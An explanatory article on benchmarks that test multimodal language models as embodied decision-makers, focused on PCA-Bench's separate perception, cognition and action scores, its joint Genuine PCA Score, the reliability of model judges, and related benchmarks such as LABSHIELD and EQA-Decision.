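# Testing multimodal language models as embodied decision-makers: benchmarks for the perception-cognition-action chain

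## What an embodied decision is, and why separate ability scores do not determine it

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, is a large language model that takes images or video as well as text. Early models mostly described pictures and answered questions about them. Researchers now also connect multimodal models to cars, household robots and game characters, where they output actions instead of replies. An embodied decision is an agent's choice of action, based on what it observes in a physical or simulated world, in pursuit of a goal. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, measure how well models make these decisions, and some cover much more of the decision than others.

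*PCA-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model receives a photograph of a traffic scene and a list of possible actions. The road ahead is clear, and a driver with a clear road has no reason to stop, so the right action is to keep driving. Chen and colleagues divide the decision into perception (picking out the fact in the image that matters), cognition (reasoning from that fact with knowledge of the world) and action (choosing the option that fits the reasoning). They took this perception-cognition-action chain from cognitive science. A similar division is common in robotics. For example, *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical robots and similar systems, splits them into perception, decision-making and action.

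The model can go wrong at any of these points. It may report a car that is not there. It may describe the empty road correctly and then conclude that the law requires a stop. Or it may reason well and still pick "slow down" from the list.

### The decision as a process

Researchers usually describe such problems with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without full knowledge of its situation. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for agents that work from images. The state of the world at each moment includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the speed of each vehicle, the timing of the traffic light and the child behind the parked van. The agent receives only an observation, here a camera image, which shows part of the state. It also receives an instruction in words, such as "drive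 to the station". Each action the agent chooses changes the state, and the new state produces a new image. The outcome is 1 if the final state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

The agent chooses its action aₜ at time t with probability π(aₜ | L, hₜ), where L is the instruction and hₜ is the history of earlier actions and images. The rule π is called a policy, and the best policy is the one most likely to succeed. The history matters because a single image may not be enough. A driver who saw a cyclist two seconds ago should allow for that cyclist even if a van now blocks the view. Some actions, such as edging forward at a blind junction, are worth taking only for the information they bring.

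Chen and colleagues reduce this process to one step. Their model receives a goal, one observation and a list of candidate actions, and it returns an action with the reasoning behind it. It receives no history, and its action has no effect on the world. Each decision is therefore an item in a static question set, a fixed list of questions with known answers in which no answer changes what the model sees next.

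Actions also come at different levels. A high-level action, such as "keep driving", is one that the model names in words and other software carries out. A low-level action is a movement command. For the robot arm in EmbodiedBench, it consists of seven numbers: three for the shift in position, three for rotation and one that opens or closes the gripper. Definitions of embodied decision-making often assume high-level actions. In *EmboMatrix* (2025), the decision is a sequence of skills that the model selects from a ready-made library, given a scene and an instruction. Chen and colleagues kept to high-level actions in 2024 because the training of language models had not linked low-level commands to their consequences. That reason has weakened since then. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations from that year in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued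 low-level robot commands directly, with no change to their weights, although object manipulation still trails their other abilities.

Dong and colleagues also define an embodied agent as a model together with a body and a harness, the software that gives the model observations and tools and carries out its commands. A test of an embodied agent therefore measures all three at once, whereas a question about a photograph comes much closer to measuring the model alone.

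### Tests of separate abilities

Most early benchmarks for multimodal models consist of isolated tests, each measuring one ability, such as object recognition, with its own questions. MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench, all collections from 2023, established this format.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two yes/no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Ten of the 14 groups of questions test perception, which covers the presence, number, position and colour of objects, printed text, and the recognition of posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks. The other four test what Fu and colleagues call cognition, which covers everyday knowledge, arithmetic, translation and computer code. In one cognition item, the model sees a down jacket and has to say whether it suits cold weather. A model that cannot recognise the jacket can only guess, so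 the benchmark only partly separates the two abilities. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe perception as the premise of cognition. A low cognition score may therefore result from a failure of perception.

In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) sorted multiple-choice questions into 20 abilities, with at least 125 questions for each. The April 2024 revision has 3,217 questions. They gave the questions to several language models without the images, checked by hand any question that more than half of those models answered correctly, and removed it if the image was unnecessary. In a procedure they call CircularEval, they also put each question to the model being tested several times with the options in a different order, and counted it as right only if the model chose correctly every time.

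SEED-Bench is larger, with 19,242 multiple-choice questions on 12 abilities, nine for still images and three for video. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SEED-Bench*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write the image questions from descriptions of each picture, using a separate prompt for each ability. The prompts were deliberately designed to isolate the abilities. A question about an object's attributes should require close attention to its appearance but not its location, and a question about location should be answerable without looking at other objects. Human annotators then chose the correct answers and assigned each question to a single ability. The ability closest to decision-making is "action prediction", in which the model watches a kitchen video and says whether the cook will next wash or slice the potatoes. But the model is predicting someone else's action, and its answer doesn't affect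 what happens next. *SEED-Bench-2* (2023) extended the collection to about 24,000 questions and 27 abilities, including image generation.

These tests are cheap and repeatable because a computer can mark a letter or a "yes" without a human judge. Liu and colleagues point out that human evaluation costs money after every experiment and that a different group of annotators may not reproduce the result. The tests are also specific enough to guide repairs. Liu and colleagues compared models from the LLaVA family that shared the same vision component and multimodal training data but had different language models. A stronger language model raised the scores in all six broad groups of abilities, most clearly in reasoning. A single success rate on a driving task would have shown an improvement but not which abilities had improved. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey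 of multimodal evaluation, likewise argues that MMBench's separate scores expose trade-offs between abilities that one overall score hides.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Reduce Tokens, Refine Semantics* (2026), a paper on faster vision-language models, reports results on MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench, and *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses MME. Because a fixed list of questions can leak into training data, *MMBench-Live* (2026) adds a method for generating new ones, 5,900 so far. New questions help with leakage, but each one is still assigned to a single ability.

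PCA-Bench scores perception, cognition and action on the same question. The more recent FoMER benchmark, from *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (2025), separates what a model perceived from how it reasoned about the next action within one embodied task. Closed-loop tests go further because each action changes the world and the model acts again on the new observation. In EmbodiedBench, when a plan fails or contains an invalid action, the agent has to plan again from wherever the failure left it.

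### Why the separate scores leave the combination open

Suppose two models answer the same ten driving questions, and a grader marks each answer for perception, reasoning and action. Both models score 8 out of 10 on all three, with their errors distributed as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception wrong on | questions 9 and 10 | questions 1 and 2 |
| Reasoning wrong on | questions 9 and 10 | questions 3 and 4 |
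| Action wrong on | questions 9 and 10 | questions 5 and 6 |
| Score for each ability | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right throughout | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two models would tie in a table of ability scores, but Model A gets the perception, reasoning and action all right on twice as many questions. Model B chose the correct action eight times, although on four of those questions it had misread the scene or reasoned badly and was right by luck.

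The example sits at the two extremes of a general rule. Write P, C and A for the shares of questions on which perception, cognition and action are correct, and J for the joint score, the share on which all three are correct. Then

max(0, P + C + A − 2) ≤ J ≤ min(P, C, A).

The upper limit holds because a question with all three stages right counts towards all three scores, so J cannot exceed the lowest. The lower limit follows from the errors. Perception fails on a share 1 − P of the questions, cognition on 1 − C and action on 1 − A. If no two of these errors fall on the same question, a share 3 − P − C − A of the questions contains an error, so J is P + C + A − 2. Overlap can only raise J, and J cannot be negative. Both limits are attainable, so the three scores alone cannot give tighter ones.

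How much this matters depends on how good the model is. With 95% on each ability, J lies between 85% and 95%, which may be close enough for many purposes. With 80% on each, J lies between 40% and 80%. The range is widest when each score is two thirds, where J can be anything from zero to two thirds. The range also grows with the number of abilities a task needs. A model could score 95% on each of twenty abilities and still get at least one of them wrong on every question, since twenty error rates of 5% add up to 100%.

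Multiplying the scores to estimate J assumes that errors at one stage are independent of errors at the others, which they rarely would be in a chain of this kind. For the two models above, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A model that misses a red light will probably also reason wrongly about it, so its errors overlap, which raises J. A model that picks "keep driving" out of habit, whatever the image shows, lowers J.

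Real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. In MME's code-reasoning group, which has 40 questions on 20 images, two models from 2023, MMICL and VisualGLM-6B, each answered 47.5% of the questions correctly. Fu and colleagues also reported that MMICL got both questions right on 30% of the images and VisualGLM-6B on none. VisualGLM-6B's 19 correct answers must therefore have come from 19 different images, a pattern much like that of a model that answers "yes" to nearly every question. The same arithmetic applies to the three stages of a decision, although each pair here tests only one ability.

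A change in scoring can even reverse the ranking of two models. On the public part of MMBench, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen-VL-Chat scored about one percentage point higher than LLaVA-v1.5-13B when each model answered every question once. When a model had to answer a question correctly under every ordering of the options to get credit, LLaVA-v1.5-13B led by 67.2% to 59.5%.

In both cases the researchers could count joint successes because they had linked two questions to one image or several attempts to one question. Isolated ability tests don't link perception, reasoning and action in this way. If the perception score comes from questions about the colour of a bus and the reasoning score from questions about down jackets, no joint successes can be counted. Adding more questions of the same kind makes each separate score more precise, but it doesn't show how often the errors would coincide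 in a decision. SEED-Bench has this limitation even though it has about six times as many questions as MMBench.

Even the bounds apply only when P, C and A come from the same questions, so they may not hold for scores from separate tests. A model that scores 80% on colour and counting questions may recognise the relevant fact in 95% of traffic scenes, or in only 50%. Putting isolated scores into the formula assumes that each ability works as well in the decision as it did on its own.

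Scoring all three abilities on the same question lets us count J directly for the scenes in the set, without that assumption. This scoring does not show what happens after the choice. In a closed-loop test, a model that brakes late meets different situations from one that brakes early, and it may recover from a mistake or make it worse. The final success rate reflects how the abilities worked together over the whole run. Identifying which ability failed in an unsuccessful run requires either a record of what the model perceived and reasoned at each step or a second run with one of the difficulties removed.

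## PCA-Bench: one image, one choice and three scores

PCA-Bench grew out of PCA-EVAL, a set of 300 questions. In October 2023, GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, was new, and many language-model agents still worked from written descriptions of their surroundings. In *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-Modal Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared making decisions directly from images with making them from written descriptions. They wrote 100 questions for each of three settings (driving, household robots and the game Minecraft), and at least three authors checked each one. Human graders scored the answers.

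Most of the same group released PCA-Bench in February 2024. It has the same kind of question but a larger test set of 808 questions. Chen and colleagues also added 7,510 machine-generated training examples and had GPT-4 grade the answers. All ten models in PCA-Bench have all three scores. In PCA-EVAL, GPT-4V was the only image-reading model with scores for perception and cognition, because the researchers found it hard to get usable explanations from the open-source models.

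### The six parts of a question

For each item, the model receives an image, a question and a list of candidate actions. A grader then scores the response against three human-written references, called anchors. The grader scores perception against one or more key concepts, which are the facts the decision depends on, cognition against the reason for the correct answer, and action against the answer itself.

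One of the Minecraft items in the paper's appendix looks like this, slightly shortened.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | A Minecraft scene with a cow close by |
| Question | The goal is to harvest beef using an iron sword. What is the next action? |
| Action candidates | Find cow; kill cow; craft iron sword; find iron ore; craft iron ingot |
| Answer | Craft iron sword |
| Reason | The player is near a cow and has no sword, but has the two ingots and the stick needed to make one |
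| Key concepts | Cow nearby; no iron sword; 2 sticks; 2 iron ingots |

The driving photographs come from TT100K, a collection of 100,000 street images with labelled traffic signs. Signs matter in 44 of the 100 driving questions in PCA-EVAL, other cars in 33 and people in 30. Some questions involve more than one. The household images come from ALFRED, a simulated home in which a robot carries out chores. For Minecraft, the annotators started from the ready-made tasks in MineDojo, a research platform built on the game.

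A task such as harvesting beef takes many steps, so the annotators first drew what Chen and colleagues call a task topology graph. Each node is an event, and the events at the ends of the branches have to happen first. For the beef task, killing the cow would depend on finding a cow and having a sword. The sword depends on a stick and two iron ingots, and the ingots depend on iron ore. The annotators could then treat each node as a separate decision with its own image. Chen and colleagues split tasks this way to give each step its own scores for perception, cognition and action, whereas a simulator would show only whether the whole task succeeded. They also wanted people to be able to test a model without running a simulator.

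Multiple-choice questions about real situations often have more than one defensible answer. To find such questions, the annotators read ChatGPT's chosen actions and explanations. When a choice differed from the answer key but the annotators judged it acceptable too, they revised the question until only one correct answer remained.

### Scoring a response

The model writes out its reasoning and then names an action. The perception score is 1 if the response correctly describes at least one key concept, in any wording, and 0 otherwise. The cognition score is 1 if the reasoning is correct, which the grader is told to judge by whether it agrees with the reference reason. The action score is 1 if the chosen action matches the answer. A model's score in each setting is its average over the questions.

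Suppose a model answering the beef question notes the cow, the two ingots, the sticks and the missing sword, and concludes that it should craft a sword. It earns 1 on all three scores. A second model notes the cow and decides to kill it straight away. It earns 1 for perception because it described a key concept, but 0 for both cognition and action because the task calls for an iron sword and the player has none.

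A third model identifies the cow and the missing sword but misses the ingots. It reasons that a sword needs iron and chooses "craft iron ingot". Its cognition and action scores are 0, but its perception score is still 1 because one key concept is enough. The scores would therefore place the error in the model's reasoning, which was sound given what it had identified, rather than in its failure to identify the ingots. For questions with several key concepts, a perception score of 1 shows that the model identified something relevant, but it may still have missed the most important fact.

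A model can also reach "craft iron sword" through faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues account for such lucky answers with the Genuine PCA Score, which counts only the questions on which all three scores are 1.

The anchors contain mistakes. In one household item from the appendix, the goal is to wash a cup, but no cup is in view. The correct answer is "find the cup", but the reference reason ends with finding a sink as the next step. A grader who followed that reason strictly would mark down a model whose reasoning led to the correct answer.

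A harder problem arises when the reference answer depends on a norm. One driving image shows an empty crosswalk. The annotators' answer is to slow down, because a driver should approach any crosswalk with care. ChatGPT, working from a text description of the scene, recommended keeping the current speed because there were no pedestrians. Chen and colleagues describe this reasoning as logical but out of line with human values.

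Under the scoring rules, ChatGPT would earn the perception point here and lose the other two. But the image alone doesn't settle whether the driver should slow down. Slowing down is the better choice when the chance that someone steps out unseen, multiplied by the harm that slowing down would then prevent, is greater than the harm caused by the delay. Someone who keeps driving may have underestimated that chance through a mistake in reasoning, perhaps by treating an empty crosswalk as proof that nobody is coming. Or they may accept the risk and care more about the delay, which is a difference in values. A cognition score of 0 doesn't distinguish between these cases. On questions like this one, the score measures agreement with the annotators about how careful a driver ought to be.

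### Zero-shot results

Chen and colleagues tested the ten models zero-shot, without training them on examples from the benchmark. The table gives the scores of five of them.

| Setting and score | GPT-4V | LLaVA1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat-PLUS | SPHINX-v1 | MiniGPT4-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: perception | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Driving: cognition | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
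| Driving: action | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Household: perception | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Household: cognition | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Household: action | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Minecraft: perception | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Minecraft: cognition | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Minecraft: action | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
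| Average: perception | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Average: cognition | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Average: action | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

GPT-4V had the highest average on all three scores. Its action score was 15 percentage points higher than that of LLaVA1.5-13B, the best open-source model. Chen and colleagues attribute the lead to better perception and more knowledge of the world, particularly in Minecraft. These models are long out of date, so the ranking is now only of historical interest. The relations between the three scores still matter because they show how much perception and action scores can differ on the same questions.

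The gap between perception and action scores is widest in the household questions. LLaVA1.5-13B scored 0.95 on perception, almost level with GPT-4V, but 0.46 on action. All ten models scored at least 0.33 lower on action than on perception in these questions. SPHINX-v1 scored 0.31 on action, which is close to guessing if the other household questions have three or four options each, like the three in the appendix.

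Part of this gap probably comes from the way the benchmark measures perception. In the cup item, the key concepts are the cup, the dish sponge and the sink, which all appear in the goal or the list of actions. In another item, which asks the robot to water a plant, the key concepts are the plant and the sprinkler, and both appear in the text. A model that restates the question will therefore mention key concepts without recognising anything in the image, and a lenient grader might give it the point. The household perception scores are therefore likely to be too high, but this problem doesn't affect the low action scores.

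In driving, by contrast, all ten models chose the right action more often than they named the relevant fact. LLaVA1.5-13B scored 0.61 on action and 0.49 on perception. Because both scores come from the same questions, it must have chosen the right action without earning the perception point on at least 12% of them. The driving items in the appendix have three options each, so a model that guessed would get about a third of such questions right.

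The bounds from the previous section show that average scores can leave the joint score very uncertain. For LLaVA1.5-13B in the household setting, averages of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.46 are compatible with any joint score from 0.03 to 0.46. The model may have been right on all three measures for nearly half of the questions or for almost none. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a joint count such as the Genuine PCA Score.

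### HOLMES: a text-only model with vision tools

GPT-4V processes the image and chooses an action in a single step. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with HOLMES, a system in which a language model that cannot process images uses other software to get information about the scene. The language model receives the question, the candidate actions and descriptions of the tools. It calls a tool, reads the output, and either calls another or gives its final action with an explanation.

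The five driving tools detect traffic signs; count cars, people and bicycles; read printed text; write a one-sentence caption; and classify the weather. The household and Minecraft tools take their information directly from the simulator. One household tool lists the objects in view, and another lists what the robot is holding. One Minecraft tool lists nearby creatures, and another lists the contents of the inventory.

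Chen and colleagues ran HOLMES with GPT-4 and with ChatGPT on 300 questions and compared the results with GPT-4V's on the same questions.

| System | Perception | Cognition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with the image | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, with tools | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT, with tools | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

GPT-4V and GPT-4 with tools scored about the same. The difference in action was 222 correct choices against 212, which is too small to say much about which approach was better. The results varied more by setting, with GPT-4 with tools doing better at driving (0.82 against 0.78 on action) and clearly worse in the household (0.56 against 0.67).

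The sign detector was trained on TT100K, which also supplied the driving photographs, so it may have had an advantage in the driving tasks that it would not have on an unfamiliar street. In the household tasks, GPT-4 had an exact list of the visible objects and still chose the wrong action in 44% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors build up over several rounds of questions and answers. The object list may also have had too little detail, since it contains names such as "chair" and "table" but no locations.

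ChatGPT's scores are further evidence that combining facts matters, since access to them accounted for only part of the difference between its decisions and GPT-4's. Both models had the same tools. In the household setting, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on perception (0.88 against 0.85) but lower on action (0.50 against 0.56). On average over the three settings, it was 8 points behind GPT-4 on perception and 20 points behind on action.

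One driving question shows what can get lost when software turns an image into text. The photograph shows a road with cars nearby. GPT-4V judged that the street was not crowded and correctly recommended driving on. GPT-4 with tools was given a count of 14 cars and recommended slowing down. This was reasonable because the counting tool gave no positions, so GPT-4 could not tell whether the cars were in a traffic jam or parked in a row.

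A better tool could have reported the positions, as the sign detector already did, but a tool's designer has to decide in advance which facts it will report, and the relevant fact differs between questions. A model with the image can look for whatever the question requires. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tools can also have the advantage, since a specialised sign detector recognised signs that GPT-4V missed.

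### Embodied Instruction Evolution

Writing these questions by hand is slow, and training a model takes thousands of them. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Embodied Instruction Evolution, a four-step procedure that uses language models and simulators to produce questions and matching images.

1. A programmer sets up an interface to the simulator, with a template whose parameters determine what the scene contains.
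2. ChatGPT receives a few sample tasks and writes more of them, which serve as seeds.
3. ChatGPT breaks each seed task into subtasks by means of a task graph, and fills in the template for each subtask.
4. The simulator builds the scenes and produces the images. If a template contains an invalid entry, such as a creature that doesn't exist in Minecraft, the simulator returns an error and the program discards the example.

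The driving questions have no such simulator, so Chen and colleagues skipped the first and last steps. They instead gave GPT-4V real traffic photographs and had it write the seed tasks from them.

The check in the fourth step catches scenes that cannot exist, but not wrong explanations of valid scenes, and Chen and colleagues found some errors of perception and reasoning among the 7,510 examples. Training on these examples still raised the average action score of LLaVA1.5-7B from 0.45 to about 0.69 and that of Qwen-VL-Chat from 0.44 to about 0.63. GPT-4V scored 0.68 without such training, and the trained models overtook it on some scores.

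It is less clear what the models had learned. The training questions have the same format as the test questions and come from the same three settings, although no image appears in both sets. Some of the gain could therefore come from familiarity with the benchmark's kinds of tasks and answers. When Chen and colleagues trained the models again on the answers alone, without the written reasoning, the action scores changed little and in no consistent direction. The models could therefore improve their choices without practising the reasoning, which gives some reason to suspect that familiarity contributed to the gain.

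Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for that result. The questions may need too little step-by-step reasoning for the practice to help, and the machine-written explanations were noisy. They also suspect that open-source models of the time had learned to connect images with language mainly from short captions, a task that makes little use of a language model's ability to reason.

### Facts and options supplied in the text

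PCA-Bench leaves out some of the work a real agent would have to do. In the household and Minecraft questions, the prompt lists what the agent is holding or carrying. Chen and colleagues included this because it is hard to read from the image and easy to get from the simulator. The choice is defensible, since a real household robot might well know from its own sensors that it is holding a sprinkler, but it affects the perception score. In the beef question, three of the four key concepts (the missing sword, the sticks and the ingots) concern the inventory. One key concept is enough for the perception point, so a model could earn it by repeating the prompt, without finding the cow.

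The prompt also supplies information that a photograph cannot show. In one driving question, the model must decide whether to overtake, and the text gives its current speed as 20 km/h.

The list of candidate actions probably helps the model more. In the beef item, the five options are roughly the steps of the task graph, so the annotator has already broken the task down and the model only has to find its place in the sequence. An agent without such a list would have to come up with crafting a sword by itself. The list also rules out impossible or irrelevant actions and can point the model to something it had missed. One option in the overtaking question, for example, is that it can't overtake now, which draws attention to that possibility.

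It is hard to tell from PCA-Bench how much difference the answer options make, because every question has them. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that work in chemistry laboratories, provides more recent evidence. A robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink area, and the researchers built 164 tasks around these scenes. They tested 33 models on the tasks in two ways.

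The first test has 1,439 multiple-choice questions about perception, reasoning and planning. In the second, which Sun and colleagues call semi-open, the model receives the images and an instruction and writes an assessment in a fixed structure. The model must name the unsafe factors and hazards, assign a risk level from 0 to 3, give a brief analysis and write a plan. It should stop and alert someone at level 2, and refuse at level 3. The Safety Score is the average of ten measures of these outputs.

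The models' semi-open scores were on average 32 points lower than their multiple-choice scores. Trained human annotators' scores dropped less, from 92.0 to 87.3.

The drop alone doesn't show how much the list of options contributes. The two tests cover different questions, and the semi-open measures are strict. For example, a model loses credit for every hazard it adds that the experts didn't list. The human annotators may also have been familiar with the categories. Comparing models avoids some of these problems because they all took the same two tests. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each got 386 of the 1,439 multiple-choice questions wrong, an accuracy of 73.2%, but their Safety Scores were 41.7 and 51.2, respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet identified more of the hazards in the scenes, and its plans matched the experts' plans more often.

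Other models with nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy differed even more. HunYuan-Standard, at 72.4%, had a Safety Score of 33.2, and InternVL3.5-8B, at 72.1%, had 17.6. InternVL3.5-8B's low score may reflect trouble following the required format more than a lack of safety, since the model scored close to zero on everything related to planning. Even without that model, the multiple-choice results would have predicted the semi-open results poorly for models in this range.

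The planning scores come closest to the question about action lists. GPT-4o correctly answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice planning questions, which cover things like the next step or the right order of steps. When it had to write a plan itself, only 32.9% of its plans agreed with the experts' plans, compared with 85.4% for the human annotators. Agreement is a demanding standard because a task can have several good plans, so Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each plan for safety and feasibility. Its own plans averaged 78.4 out of 100. They consider these ratings too generous, since a plan can sound plausible and still break a safety rule. GPT-4o's actual planning ability is presumably somewhere between what the 32.9% agreement and the 78.4 rating suggest.

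This evidence is about laboratory safety in 2026, and the effect may well differ in size for driving or Minecraft. But it gives good reason to read PCA-Bench's action scores as measuring how well a model chooses among good suggestions. A model that had to come up with the action itself would probably do worse.

### Still images and unfolding situations

Chen and colleagues list the static setting as a limitation. A model that wastes its iron ingots at one step still has them at the next. An agent that chose correctly 69% of the time, as GPT-4V did in Minecraft, would get five steps in a row right only about 16% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure could be lower if early mistakes make later steps harder, or higher if the agent notices its mistakes and tries again, but a benchmark of single questions can't measure either effect.

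A still image also doesn't show what happened before it. A person with a hand on a kettle may have just put it down or be about to pick it up, and the right next action depends on which.

*Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this with EQA-Decision, a set of more than four million question-answer pairs about scenes, spatial relations, task progress and "instant decisions". The roughly one million pairs about instant decisions come from videos of people and robots at work, in which annotators had labelled each action with its time. Gong and colleagues selected stretches where the labels are no more than five seconds apart and took random frames between them, so many of the images show an action in progress.

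For each frame, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the neighbouring labels and a description of the overall task. It summarised which step was under way, how far that step had progressed and where the relevant objects were. The summaries and frames were then used to write questions about what to do next. People checked random samples and removed ambiguous or inconsistent items.

The resulting benchmark has 2,118 questions that do not appear in the training data, 522 of them on instant decisions. GPT-5 rates most answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the reference, and Gong and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. On instant decisions, GPT-5 itself scored 62.3, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 54.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.6. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking was 7 points behind GPT-5 on instant decisions but ahead of it on static scenes, where it scored 76.8 and GPT-5 scored 70.7.

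The questions now concern a moment within a longer activity, but the question set is still static because the model's answers don't affect what happens next in the video. The reference answer also depends on what the original person or robot did, so a sensible alternative may get a low rating.

Gong and colleagues also trained their own model, RoboDecision-8B, on the data, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They then repeated the training, leaving out one kind of question each time. Leaving out the instant-decision questions tests whether better separate abilities lead to better decisions.

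| Ability | Before training | Trained without decision questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scenes | 70.5 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Depth and spatial relations | 54.8 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Locating objects and regions | 35.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Temporal reasoning | 24.0 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Planning | 54.0 | 60.1 | 65.0 |
| Instant decisions | 54.3 | 55.8 | 69.9 |

When the training left out decision questions, the model improved by 6 to 32 points on each of the other five abilities, but its decisions hardly improved. They improved by about 16 points when the training included decision questions. Training on some of the other abilities also helped the model make decisions. When Gong and colleagues kept the decision questions but left out those on spatial relations, the decision score fell from 69.9 to 60.1, and without the questions on task progress it fell to 58.3.

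The result may mean that a model needs practice in combining its abilities, as well as the abilities themselves. But training on decision questions also teaches a model what kind of answer scores well, how detailed it should be and which kinds of next step are common in the annotations. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because the training and test questions come from the same procedure.

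## How PCA-Bench detects right choices made for wrong reasons

In their 2023 paper on PCA-EVAL, Chen and colleagues wrote that a deficiency in perception, cognition or action would "inevitably" lead to an incorrect answer. If so, a correct action would prove that the model had also perceived the scene and reasoned correctly, and the action score would be enough. The same sentence in the 2024 paper on PCA-Bench has "possibly" instead of "inevitably". Some correct actions may then be luck, so the benchmark needs a way to find them.

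### Where lucky answers come from

Chen and colleagues describe two sources of lucky answers, one of which is a model's tendency to choose the cautious option by default. In one driving item, heavy snow is falling and the question is what to do "if you want to drive forward safely". The options are to slow down, keep driving or call the police. A model that recommends slowing down in most situations gets this right without noticing the snow, and the word "safely" also steers it toward that answer.

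The other source is a preference for one answer position. A model that tends to pick option A gets a high action score if A is often correct, whatever the images show. MMBench's method of repeating each question with the options reordered would expose this habit but not the cautious default, because "slow down" stays correct wherever it appears in the list. Checking the model's stated perception and reasoning can in principle catch both.

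The Genuine PCA Score is the share of questions on which a model's perception, cognition and action scores are all 1, so it excludes right choices made for wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues found that it was on average more than 10 percentage points below the action score for every model they tested. Their online leaderboard takes both scores into account.

GPT-4V's averages of 0.86 for perception, 0.70 for cognition and 0.68 for action don't determine its joint score, which could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.68. Nearly two thirds of its correct actions would be lucky at the lower limit, and none at the upper. The reported gap puts the joint score below 0.58, so more than one in seven of its correct actions came with a perception or cognition score of 0.

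Some of these cases may not be luck. The model may have detected the snow without mentioning it, or the grader may have made a mistake. The response format could also matter, because PCA-Bench asks only for the reasoning and the action, so a model that gives a brief explanation has fewer chances to name a key concept. In PCA-EVAL, the model wrote a separate description of the image, and the perception score was based on that description.

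### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 scores each response using the question, the options and the three anchors, without seeing the images. For each score, it writes down its evidence before giving a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues argue that the anchors protect the judge from known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. But GPT-4 cannot check anything the anchors leave out, so a response that mentions the snow and an imaginary pedestrian would probably still earn the perception point.

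To test the judge, three human experts scored 300 responses, drawn equally from the three settings, and Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with the majority verdict. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of points at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. GPT-4's kappa was 0.71 for perception, 0.82 for cognition and 0.94 for action.

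Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score substantially. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, reports that its model judge and human annotators agreed on 66.5% of image items. Both marked between 50% and 60% of all outputs as correct, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, was only 0.28 for the image items.

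If GPT-4 and the experts each gave the perception point to half of the responses, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they disagreed on about 15% of them. If they each gave it to 80%, they would have disagreed on about 9%, which is roughly the size of the gap between the action score and the Genuine PCA Score. Some of these disagreements would cancel out, and others would fall on questions that the model got wrong anyway, but a gap of 10 points could still include a fair number of grading errors. The three separate kappas also don't show how reliable the joint score is.

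Smaller open models were much worse judges. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had kappas of 0.20 for perception, 0.11 for cognition and 0.06 for action, although scoring the action only requires comparing the tested model's choice with the correct one in the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 0.60 for action. Chen and colleagues report that the open judges gave scores that were too high on all three measures. Such a judge would miss lucky answers, because it would credit the faulty perception or reasoning behind them.

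### Newer evidence on model judges

*ProJudge* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for judges of multimodal reasoning, noted that the reliability of such judges was rarely scrutinised, but several groups have since tested it. *VisualPRM* (2025) provides 2,866 worked solutions to multimodal problems, with a label for every step, and the judge has to find every wrong step. *Athena* (2025) reports that most open models with about 7 billion parameters did no better than random guessing on this test. Athena's own model of the same size, trained to judge steps, did better than proprietary models.

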